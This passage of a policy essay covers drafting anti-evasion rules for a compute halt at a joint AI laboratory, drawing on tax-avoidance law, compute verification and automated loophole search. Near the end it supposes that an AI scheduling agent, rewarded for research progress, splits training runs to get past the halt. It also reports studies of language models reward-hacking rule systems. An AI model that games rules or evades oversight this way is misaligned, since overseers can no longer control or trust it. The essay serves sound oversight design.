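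The European Union has a similar regime for cross-border arrangements, called DAC6. Its hallmarks include buying a loss-making company to use its losses, much as Matco did in *Deans Knight*. Some hallmarks apply only if a tax advantage is one of the arrangement's main benefits. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that member states had shared more than 53,000 reports by the end of 2023, 49.3% of them from Germany. Tax officials in five other countries had used only 16% of a sample of 50 reports they had received. None of the five countries had imposed a penalty for failing to report. Advisers with offices in several countries could choose where to report, including in a country that did not consider the arrangement reportable.

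The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) estimates that the EU's wider system for sharing tax information brings in about €6.8 billion a year, but attributes none of it to DAC6 reports. DAC6 may still deter some schemes, but that effect is hard to measure. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (June 2026) puts the cost of complying with DAC6 at up to about €340 million a year and would delete the most generic hallmarks. Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation* notes that these include the confidentiality hallmark.

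American taxpayers must report five kinds of transaction, including any that the tax authority has listed by name. In 2000 the authority listed a scheme called Son of BOSS, which created artificial losses. By March 2005 it had collected more than $3.2 billion in a settlement with users, many of whom it had traced through promoters' client lists. A company that fails to report a listed transaction can owe a penalty of up to $200,000 even if the scheme turns out to be lawful. The authority also has at least a year after it receives the information to assess the tax, so hiding a scheme does not help a taxpayer outlast the time limit. But in 2022 an appeals court struck down one listing because the authority had skipped public consultation. A laboratory's charter should therefore expressly allow evaluators to add a warning sign at short notice.

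### Warning signs for an AI laboratory

A hallmark for AI should be something an engineer can recognise without deciding whether the project is abusive.

| Warning sign | Possible evasion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A run planned at 80–100% of a limit | Part of a larger run | The team is obeying the limit |
| A project renamed or moved within 60 days of a halt vote | Relabeling | Ordinary reorganisation |
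| A run that starts from a halted project's checkpoint | Continuing halted work | A permitted repair |
| An "evaluation" that saves new weights or full graded solutions | Hidden training | A search for hidden abilities |
| An exempt project using ten times the usual compute | Capabilities work under an exempt label | An unusually hard question |
| A motion reworded so that it needs fewer votes | Avoiding the 70-vote or 51-vote rule | A genuine change of plan |

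The last sign applies to both camps. Confidentiality is missing because almost all frontier work is confidential, so it would distinguish nothing.

Every sign has an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a report and perhaps a question, never directly to a penalty. Suppose the laboratory starts 200 projects a month and four are evasive. If one sign appears in 90% of evasive projects and 10% of honest ones, it flags about 23 projects, of which fewer than four are evasive. If evaluators investigate only projects with two such signs, and the signs are independent, they investigate about five, of which three are evasive. In practice the signs will often occur together for honest reasons, because a halt vote makes many teams rename and resize projects in the same week. The Dutch tax authority similarly scores each DAC6 report it receives and has a specialist team read the riskiest.

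British law also covers schemes with no outside promoter, which is the usual situation in a laboratory. The user must then report, typically within 30 days of the first transaction, according to RegFollower. That is too late for AI, because a hundred thousand chips at full speed would finish a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. The Commission's proposal would count from the first step of implementation and give advisers 90 days instead of 30. This spares them from reporting plans that nobody carries out, but it would work even less well for a halt. The project leader should report five working days before the run starts. The contractor that runs the computers should report separately, so that the evaluators can compare the two reports.

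Cloud companies could provide similar reports about work done elsewhere. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten of them can host frontier training. These companies already know their customers and can record the chips, running time and network traffic of each job without reading code. If they shared this information, a regulator could link jobs split between accounts. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so moving a checkpoint between providers leaves noticeable traffic. Seferis and Fist expect that secret training would still be possible, but they aim to stretch it from the usual 100 days or so to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. Their main unmet assumption is that countries will agree on a body to receive the reports.

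The list of signs will also become outdated. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. EU law required a review of the DAC6 hallmarks every two years, but the Commission missed the first deadline in 2022, and legislators later merged the duty into a broader review. A board could instead let each sign lapse after a year unless the evaluators renew it.

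### Compute records that outsiders can check

Warning signs are only as reliable as the records they are based on. Larsen and Dean propose "verified compute allocation disclosures", which would supply these records through job logs, reports every two weeks that include randomly sampled projects, and an outside audit.

The log entry for each research job would record its code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it. An auditor could then trace a chain of automated jobs back to a person. Entries for running finished models would include the conversations, except where the company has promised a customer not to keep them. The public report would also describe the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. Larsen and Dean want false reports to have consequences, so they would begin with the safety framework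 that California's SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties.

Larsen and Dean say that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, they think the error could fall to about 6% even with that incentive. Executives might still lie, and staff might hide work from their own leaders. Capabilities work could also end up on outside computers or in the wrong category, so they would have each report state explicitly that the company is not doing either.

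How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company with a million chips and a 15% cap could hide 60,000 chips on top of its permitted 150,000, exceeding the cap by 40%. The same error is less serious for a limit on each model. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could hide 6,000. If each ran at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, together they could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is less than a tenth of the halt's limit, though it might be enough to make an existing model noticeably better.

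The auditor has to check that the visible chips are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no hidden ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every kind of slowdown, including waiting periods and approvals for training runs, needs both checks. Otherwise, a company could run a restricted model on hidden chips, or have another company's model do the research. For the first check, auditors need wide access. Anthropic plans to give its outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

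Physical measurements could provide evidence that the developer does not control. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current a chip drew while idle, training models and running finished ones. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a thousand chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. Outside staff should supervise the recording used to train the detector, to ensure that it contains only permitted work.

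David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready, and that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. A joint laboratory is easier to check than a rival's data centre, because its members can station inspectors inside from the start. The members' own national laboratories are harder to check than the joint one.

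### State of mind and the burden of proof

Suppose a run reaches 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP during the halt, and the team blames a faulty counter. Whether this is a breach depends on the state of mind the rule requires.

| Standard | What the accuser must show | Result if the counter really failed | Best use in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The run passed the limit | Breach | Stopping the run and freezing the model |
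| Knowledge | Someone also knew the true total, or avoided finding out | Breach only if somebody had noticed | Penalties on the laboratory or a manager |
| Intent | The team also meant to get round the halt | No breach | Dismissal, or a charge of deliberate splitting |

Strict liability is fair for stopping a run, because a model is equally capable whether or not its creators meant to exceed the limit. Punishing engineers on the same basis would be harsh and might lead them to hide honest mistakes. Intent is the hardest standard to prove, and careless wording can make it harder. In Ratzlaf, the word "willfully" meant that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew his conduct was illegal.

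In a large laboratory, one engineer may know which checkpoint a run started from, another how much compute it has used, and a lawyer what the halt forbids. An American appeals court faced the problem of scattered knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to extend this idea to intent. The rules for a halt could combine employees' knowledge when setting penalties for the laboratory, but judge each individual on what that person knew. This would give managers a reason to connect the records.

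The draft anti-avoidance clause places the burden of proof on the accuser, who may have no access to the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, but Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. The court therefore let Britain rely more heavily on indirect evidence, and inferred that Albania must have known about the minefield. Britain still bore the burden of proof, and the inference had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

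A halt can go further, because its members agree in advance which records to keep. The accuser should still have to convince the tribunal, but the developer should have to produce the evidence. If required records are missing, the tribunal should assume that they would have counted against the developer. For example, if the records left out 2 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, the tribunal would add 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to the model's total unless the developer could show what the chips were doing. Westover and Sheffield similarly prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities work. EU governments have also listed a reversed burden of proof among the measures they may use against arrangements involving uncooperative tax havens.

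The presumption should cover only records that the rules already required. Otherwise, a cautious state could demand a new kind of document and treat its absence as proof of guilt. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the parties agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. For the run with the faulty counter, the evaluators might first ask for the logs, then inspect the machine, and finally interview the staff. Each later step would have to be justified by the results of the one before.

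### Advance rulings and safe harbours

All this leaves honest teams unsure what they may do. A safe harbour helps by describing an activity so exactly that anyone can see it is permitted. One example is "A test is not training if the model's weights are identical before and after it and the team keeps only the scores." An advance ruling covers a single project that fits no such description. The team sets out its plan, and the evaluators give a ruling that they must follow if the plan is accurate.

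Before a meeting, any member could also ask the tribunal to rule on whether a proposal needs 40, 51 or 70 votes, so that the board does not decide the question by the majority in dispute.

An advance ruling can remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. Ireland gave Apple a tax ruling in 1991, which stayed in use until another replaced it in 2007. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that the two rulings had given Apple unlawful state aid, and that Ireland had to recover about €13 billion. Governments also find it hard to withdraw benefits they have granted. The Court of Auditors examined 53 harmful tax regimes that let existing users keep their benefits after abolition, and found that these users kept them for between three and 17 years.

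The facts behind an advance ruling may change within a week in an AI laboratory. A team might get approval to teach an old model to refuse dangerous requests, then notice that adding programming tasks improves it in other ways. The ruling should therefore name the starting checkpoint, the data, the maximum FLOP and the permitted use of the result, and lapse if any of them changes. It should also expire after 90 days even if nothing has changed, because a technique that looked harmless at approval may be dangerous a few months later. A team that wants more time can apply again.

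Teams may also seek a favorable ruling by asking several evaluators or rewording a refused request. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being wrongly approved, five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one wrong approval. The laboratory should keep one list of requests, choose the evaluator at random, and require each team to disclose earlier refusals. A team could also split a project into parts and seek a separate ruling on each, so a ruling should never protect more than the part it covers.

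Publishing rulings makes it easier to spot shopping for favourable ones and lets other teams ask for the same treatment. In 2014 journalists published hundreds of leaked Luxembourg tax rulings, and EU governments then agreed to share their cross-border rulings through a central directory. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that many of the summaries in the directory lacked detail, which limits their use. A laboratory has a better reason for secrecy, since a full ruling might reveal a new training method. It could give the full text to all the members' inspectors and publish a shorter version with the reasons.

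Teams will operate close to the limit of any safe harbour. This does no harm if the drafter sets the limit well below the point of danger and requires teams using the safe harbour to report what they do. DAC6 similarly makes the use of unilateral safe-harbour rules a hallmark for reporting. If a ruling or safe harbour proves mistaken, a team that relied on it should not be punished, but it should not be allowed to use a dangerous model.

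### Why a fine comes too late

Suppose a forbidden run starts on the first day of a 180-day halt and takes 60 days, and the tribunal needs another 90 days to decide the case. The laboratory's engineers may spend those 90 days using the new model to build the next one, and a fine alone would not undo that work. A joint laboratory would also pay the fine with its members' money, so if contributions are proportional to votes, the cautious states would pay 40% of the fine for a run they had tried to stop.

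A developer can also decide that breaking a rule is worth the fine. In August 2021 Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, bought the cancer-test developer Grail while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to keep the businesses separate and in 2023 fined it €432 million, finding that it had weighed a possible fine against the cost of abandoning the purchase. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had authority to review the deal, so Illumina no longer owed the fine. The order to keep the companies apart had at least preserved the option of separating them. The case also shows why the charter should settle the evaluators' jurisdiction before a dispute arises.

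The pause proposed for questioned runs should therefore be a formal order, called an interim suspension. It should bind the contractor directly, because a board in which the fast camp has 60 votes might decline to pass it on. To get the order, the evaluators should have to show a serious question about the run and a risk of irreversible harm, without first having to prove the breach.

At $2 per chip-hour, a 14-day suspension that leaves 100,000 chips idle wastes about $67 million. The laboratory can reduce this loss by running already approved models on the chips for outside customers, as Lifland and colleagues suggest for a general pause. If the suspended run proves lawful, the laboratory should get the lost chip-hours back in any later allowance. Only the evaluators should be able to order a suspension, and the ten-day deadline should still apply, because a cautious state could otherwise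 use suspension as a second veto.

If the run has already finished, the tribunal also needs the power to freeze the resulting model. The freeze should cover its weights, later versions, models distilled from it and training data it has produced. Evaluators should still be able to test a sealed copy, and the filed fingerprint of each checkpoint would help them confirm that nobody is using other copies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission went further than a freeze and made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion should wait for a final decision, because a wrongly deleted model is expensive to replace.

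A freeze that ended with the halt would hardly punish anyone. A law-abiding team could start its run on day 180 and have its model on day 240, while a team that cheated would have one ready on day 180. The freeze should last at least until day 240, and longer if some breaches escape detection. To cancel the expected gain from cheating, it must continue for G(1 − p)/p days after day 240, where G is the head start from an undetected breach (here 180 days) and p is the chance of detection. That is 45 days with an 80% chance of detection and 180 days with a 50% chance, so better auditing allows milder remedies.

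The calculation leaves out what the engineers learned from the forbidden run. The tribunal can deduct the chip-hours from the laboratory's next allowance, but it cannot take back that knowledge, so for this kind of gain, suspending the run early is far more effective than any remedy after it ends.

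## Assembling the clauses and testing them on worked cases

A team should be able to learn from one short text whether it may start a job during a halt. The example below combines the clauses for the invented laboratory. In it, "nobody" covers the laboratory, its contractors and its members' own programmes, and a "score" is a result on the outside evaluators' capability index.

1. Purpose. "A halt keeps the laboratory from obtaining a more capable model while members deal with a danger named in the vote. The 70-vote rule keeps people from relying on a new model before members accept its risks, and the 51-vote rule keeps a minority from blocking other work."
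2. Limit. "During a halt, nobody may train a model past 10^27 FLOP, or go on training a model that scores more than 3 points above the laboratory's best model on the date of the vote."
3. Counting. "A model's FLOP include all the training from which its weights descend, with each run counted once. Runs that would serve little purpose without each other count as one run."
4. Deployment. "Until members with 70 votes approve it, nobody may rely on a laboratory model that scores more than 3 points above the last one they approved, except to learn about the model itself. An approval covers only the users and tools it names."
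5. Safety research. "The evaluators may exempt training whose design and conduct are reasonable for answering a registered safety question, up to 10^26 FLOP in all during a halt. Nobody may use the resulting weights for anything else."
6. Substance. "The evaluators shall classify an activity by what it does and who relies on the result, whatever its name and whoever carries it out."
7. Other methods. "During a halt, nobody may use any method, including one that changes no weights, to give the laboratory a system that scores more than 3 points above its best model on the date of the vote."
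8. Abuse. "Where no other article prevents it, the tribunal shall undo an advantage, including a block obtained with fewer votes, if it was a main purpose of an arrangement and nobody could reasonably reconcile it with Article 1."
9. Safe harbours. "A team may always run a test that leaves a model's weights identical and keeps only the scores, or make a software change that alters neither weights nor scores. It may also give a model that was past 10^27 FLOP on the date of the vote up to 10^25 FLOP of further training, in total for all teams and copies, within the 3-point limit."

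The text does not count the compute used for a teacher model, because the score limit stops any student much stronger than the models the laboratory already had. A waiting period before internal use would go into Article 4.

### The order of application

Whoever decides a case should start with the articles that need the least judgement:

1. Check the safe harbours in Article 9. If the activity fits one exactly, the team may go ahead.
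2. Compare the recorded compute and scores with the limits in Articles 2, 3 and 4.
3. If the activity breaks the training limit, ask whether the evaluators have exempted it under Article 5.
4. If anyone disputes the team's description, classify the activity under Article 6 and repeat the earlier steps with the corrected description.
5. If the activity still seems lawful, test what it produces under Article 7.
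6. If nothing else prevents the advantage, the tribunal may consider Article 8.

Article 1 guides the reading of all the others, but nobody can breach it on its own.

With this order, most teams get an answer without asking anyone. If the laboratory starts 200 projects a month, software might settle 180 of them from the register, leaving 20 for the evaluators and perhaps one or two a year for the tribunal. If the tribunal began with Article 8, every project near a limit would start with an argument about motives. The drawback is that if the safe harbour in Article 9 is drafted too widely, it defeats every other article until someone amends it, so reviewers should test that article hardest.

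### Ten cases

Suppose a six-month halt is in force. The laboratory's best model scores 140, took more than 10^27 FLOP to train, and is the last model members approved.

| Case | Facts | Deciding article | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates spread over months | A base model of 6 × 10^26 FLOP gets four monthly updates of 1.5 × 10^26 | 3, with 2 | Starting checkpoint and FLOP of each run | Must stop during the third update |
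| Work moved outside | A contractor trains a model to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP on the laboratory's data and hands over the weights | 6, with 2 | Contract, data transfers, location of the weights | Must stop at 10^27 |
| Weight-changing "evaluation" | A team spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the best model and keeps the new weights | 6, with 2 and 9 | Hashes before and after | Forbidden |
| "Preview" | 5 million people use a model scoring 146; 20,000 send feedback | 4 | Account and usage logs | Needs 70 votes |
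| Switch to reinforcement learning | After 8 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would raise a model from 137 to 149 | 2 | A test after every 10^25 FLOP | Must stop at the third test |
| Security patch | 4 × 10^23 FLOP on the best model; score unchanged | 9 | Register entry, one test | Allowed |
| Small safety experiment | 12 runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on copies of the best model, later deleted | 9 | Register entries, deletion record | Allowed |
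| Software update called "training" | Members with 40 votes try to halt an update to the program that schedules jobs | 9 | Hashes and scores before and after | Ordinary business, 51 votes |
| Outside subscription | The laboratory's lawyers use another company's public model, which scores 150 | 7 | Invoice | Forbidden |
| Research on methods | 2,000 experiments of 9 × 10^22 FLOP; no resulting model scores above 110 | None | Register entries | Allowed |

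The text produces the wrong result in the last two cases. Article 7 stops the lawyers from using a product that anyone can buy, which protects nobody. The research on methods is a more serious problem. The experiments use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and produce no strong model, but the engineers learn which training methods work and can use the best one on the day the halt ends. A separate limit on chip-hours for capabilities work would cover this research.

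In the reinforcement learning case, the score rises by 2.4 points between tests, so the model reaches 144.2, slightly over the limit of 143, before anyone stops it. More frequent tests would reduce the overshoot but interrupt more honest runs. A preview of a model scoring 142 would need no vote, even if the model had a dangerous skill that the index does not measure. The cautious members would be right about the software update if it also gave the model better tools and raised its score to 144, because Article 7 would then forbid it.

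The security patch and the safety experiment are both lawful, but they draw on the same compute allowance. The experiment uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves enough for ten patches. The text forbids an eleventh patch, however urgent. The board could reserve part of the allowance for security, or require experiments to go through Article 5.

### Tightening one clause

A team could also exploit the old-model allowance. It could spend 9 × 10^24 FLOP training the best model on programming tasks and raise its score to 142.5, and Article 9 would permit this. The obvious response is to cut the allowance. Suppose that five honest jobs also need it during the halt:

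- correcting an error about drug doses, 8 × 10^22 FLOP
- the security patch, 4 × 10^23
- teaching the model to stop refusing harmless questions, 9 × 10^23
- adding a new member's language, 2 × 10^24
- the safety experiment, 6 × 10^24

| Allowance (FLOP) | Programming run | Honest jobs caught, if the smallest go first |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Allowed | None |
| 10^24 | Stopped, though a run a ninth of the size could replace it | 3 of 5: refusals, language, safety experiment |
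| 10^23 | Stopped | 4 of 5, including the security patch |

At 10^24, the safety team could still apply for an exemption, but the other two teams could not, because Article 5 covers only safety research.

The board would do better to leave the allowance alone and let old models gain only 1 point instead of 3, because the size of a job is a poor indicator of whether it is honest. The lower limit would stop the programming run, which gains 2.5 points, but none of the five honest jobs if they leave the models' scores unchanged. Noise in the tests could still cause false alarms. If repeated scores of an unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, each honest job has a 2.3% chance of appearing to gain more than 1 point, and there is an 11% chance that at least one of the five will. Testing a model again before stopping the work would remove nearly all these false alarms.

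### Paying people to find the gaps

The drafter chose these ten cases, so they mostly test problems the drafter had already thought of. Before adoption, the board should pay people who had no part in the drafting to look for ways around the text. It could ask one group to get a model scoring 150 by the end of the halt without breaching any article, and another to block next year's budget with 40 votes. Yew and colleagues did a similar exercise on the EU's AI Act. The board could pay for any plan that fits their definition of avoision, which is obeying the text while defeating its purpose.

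Reviewers should look for activities that people could label differently under different rules. Ford imported vans from Turkey with rear seats fitted and paid the 2.5% American duty on passenger vehicles. It then removed the seats and sold the vehicles as cargo vans, which are subject to a 25% duty. Ford paid $365 million in 2024 to settle the government's claims. Similarly, a laboratory team might call a job "training" when it asks for chips and "evaluation" once a halt begins.

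A board also needs to know how many gaps its reviewers have missed. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, describe a method that could help, although they designed it to test AI models. Lawyers planted subtle flaws in real statutes, such as a slightly narrower definition that removed a duty elsewhere in the act. Each flaw took three to ten hours to design.

Suppose the board plants ten flaws in a copy of the charter, and the reviewers find seven of them along with 14 real gaps. If real gaps are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 70% of the real gaps. That suggests there are about 20, with about six still undiscovered. Software engineers use the same technique, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate is too low if the real gaps are subtler than the planted ones, which is likely when they come from unforeseen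 interactions between articles.

### Automated search for loopholes

AI models can search a draft for loopholes far more cheaply than lawyers can. The best-known work is on tax. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme reconstructed 36 known American tax schemes, spending at least nine hours of expert time on each. They gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in seven.

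One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer holds most of an investment fund, which makes two opposite bets, so one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first and passes the loss to its investors. Other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning bet before the year ends. If each bet moves by $100 and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 20%, the taxpayer deducts $90 and reports only $20 of gain, although the fund has broken even.

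The researchers think the scheme would probably fail in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). General doctrines and disclosure rules can therefore catch a scheme that no specific rule covers. The models were poor at rejecting bad schemes. When the researchers made each of the 36 schemes unworkable by changing one step, OpenAI's o3 still rated 12 of them legally arguable, and Claude 4 rated 20 of them legally arguable. A board that used these models would need lawyers to sort the real gaps from the false ones.

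Models can also find loopholes when nobody has asked for any. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 sets of rules that authorities had amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. They used reinforcement learning to train a mid-sized open model to score well in a simulation of each set. The model's strategies matched 61% of the removed amendments. In the rules on drug patents, early strategies matched loopholes that the United States closed in 2003 and 2013, and later ones matched reforms that Congress has only debated. Drawing many answers from the model without this training matched 54%, so a board that cannot train a model could still get most of the benefit.

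After each round, the system added a rule against every successful strategy, but new loopholes kept appearing through 100 rounds. Many patches blocked the wording of the last exploit but not the underlying mechanism. Making the penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total number the model found. The model identified only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative, so the system that finds gaps should not also judge them. These results come from simulations in which another AI model decided which strategies matched, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues recommend stress-testing rules in this way before they take effect, with human experts checking each result.

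Models did less well at finding planted flaws, and the best of the six that Sadler and Sherburn tested found only 10% of them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, notes that no model ever solved four of the nine puzzles, and that the models had no tools or internet search. The models also dated from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of apparently unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. The researchers add that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. A new laboratory's tribunal would have had little practice at that, so its charter should start with fewer gaps.

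Another approach translates the rules into code and searches every path through them. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, did this for a multinational company that earns money from a patent. Their program could add a subsidiary in another country and rent or transfer the patent to it. It compared thousands of company structures that did the same business and ranked them by profit after tax. If the law had no loopholes, these profits would be nearly equal. Instead, they fell in steep steps, and the most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions behind a well-known scheme, the Dutch sandwich.

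A drafter could model the specimen text in the same way. The program would track each model's compute, score and owner, and the moves might be to train, distil, merge, rename or transfer a model. With five moves there are 19,530 sequences of up to six steps, few enough for a computer to check every one. Any sequence that breaches no article and ends with a model scoring above 143 is a gap. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) compares such checks with a program that Microsoft began using to catch faults in device drivers, a frequent cause of Windows crashes, before shipping them.

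Translating a rule into code forces the programmer to decide what it means. TaxProf Blog's *SSRN Review Roundup Marks Reviews Lawsky's Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (2026) describes an attempt to encode a section of the American tax code in which two provisions fit together badly. The easiest solution was to follow the tax authority's forms, which had already settled the question. A new charter has no such forms, and code cannot settle what is "reasonable" under Articles 5 and 8, so code best suits Articles 2, 3 and 4. For abuse of the voting rules, a simulation with several competing agents may work better. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes one such simulation, LEGALSIM, which searches for strategies that are procedurally valid but harmful.

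### The people looking for gaps have the same tools

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme warned in *Shelter Check*, their 2022 proposal for such a tool, that the treasury could lose a huge amount of revenue without noticing if large accounting or law firms developed it first. They have since given all 36 reconstructed schemes to researchers at the tax authority but published only five.

*Can we rely on law* considers whether regulators or companies gain more when both have such tools. A regulator can draft in private, reserve the best models for its own use and restrict where the regulated work takes place. But once it publishes the rules, a company can secretly search them for loopholes with newer models, and may need only one good one. The essay is optimistic about regulators that prepare for this and pessimistic about those that carry on as usual.

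A joint laboratory is an especially hard case, because the people bound by its rules build the best tool for finding gaps in them. The evaluators should therefore be able to search the text with the newest model. The specimen accidentally forbids this if the model is unapproved, because looking for loopholes means relying on its outputs for something other than learning about the model. Article 4 needs an exception for the evaluators, who should repeat the search with each new model.

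The results from Liu and colleagues also expose a weakness in Article 8. An AI agent that schedules the laboratory's jobs, and was rewarded in training for research progress, might split a run into lawful pieces without anyone intending to avoid the halt. The tribunal would struggle to show that the advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. Articles 2, 3 and 7 would still apply because they do not depend on purpose. For the remaining cases, the drafter could add that a team is responsible for its AI agents' actions as if the team had planned them.

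### Keeping the text up to date

Even well-tested rules fail in unexpected ways and can take a long time to repair. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members, including the deputy prime minister, turned out to hold a second citizenship, often without knowing it. Sadler and Sherburn estimate that the resulting disruption lasted about 18 months.

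A charter can allow quicker repairs by putting its numbers in a schedule that is easier to amend than the articles. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for amending its lists of chemicals, but the first additions, which included the Novichok agents, still took from October 2018 to June 2020. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. That power doesn't ensure updates, and in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to using it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its threshold from 2027.

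For the laboratory, the evaluators could review the schedule every six months and propose changes. A stricter number could take effect at once, subject to confirmation by 40 votes, like an entry in the annex of forbidden methods. A looser number would need 70 votes, since the fast camp could otherwise use its 60 votes to end a halt by raising the limit. *Can we rely on law* suggests a similar model from American export and sanctions officials, who sometimes issue a rule first and collect comments later. The essay concedes that this can confuse the people who have to comply.

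The charter should also say what happens if nobody does a review. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After six months, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP would take about 5.8 × 10^26. If the limit automatically fell to that figure whenever the evaluators missed a review, the halt would stay about as strict as before, and those who want faster development would have a reason to want the review.

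Every amendment needs testing against the ten cases and any gaps found since, because a repair can open a new gap. For example, if the board dealt with the lawyers' subscription by adding an exception to Article 7 for "any system on general sale", an outside company could put a strong model on sale for one day so that the laboratory could buy it. Requiring the model to have had, say, 10,000 unrelated paying customers for at least 90 days would make this much harder.

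Changes to safe harbours should apply only to work that starts after the board publishes them. Suppose the board cuts the old-model allowance to 10^24 FLOP after the safety team has used 6 × 10^24. If the cut applied to past work, the team would have used six times the allowance, even though it followed the rules in force at the time. Either camp could use such changes to punish projects it had failed to stop, and teams could no longer rely on safe harbours. A suitable clause might read: "A change to Article 9 does not make earlier work a breach. This clause gives nobody a right to continue that work, and the evaluators may still suspend the use of a model they find dangerous."
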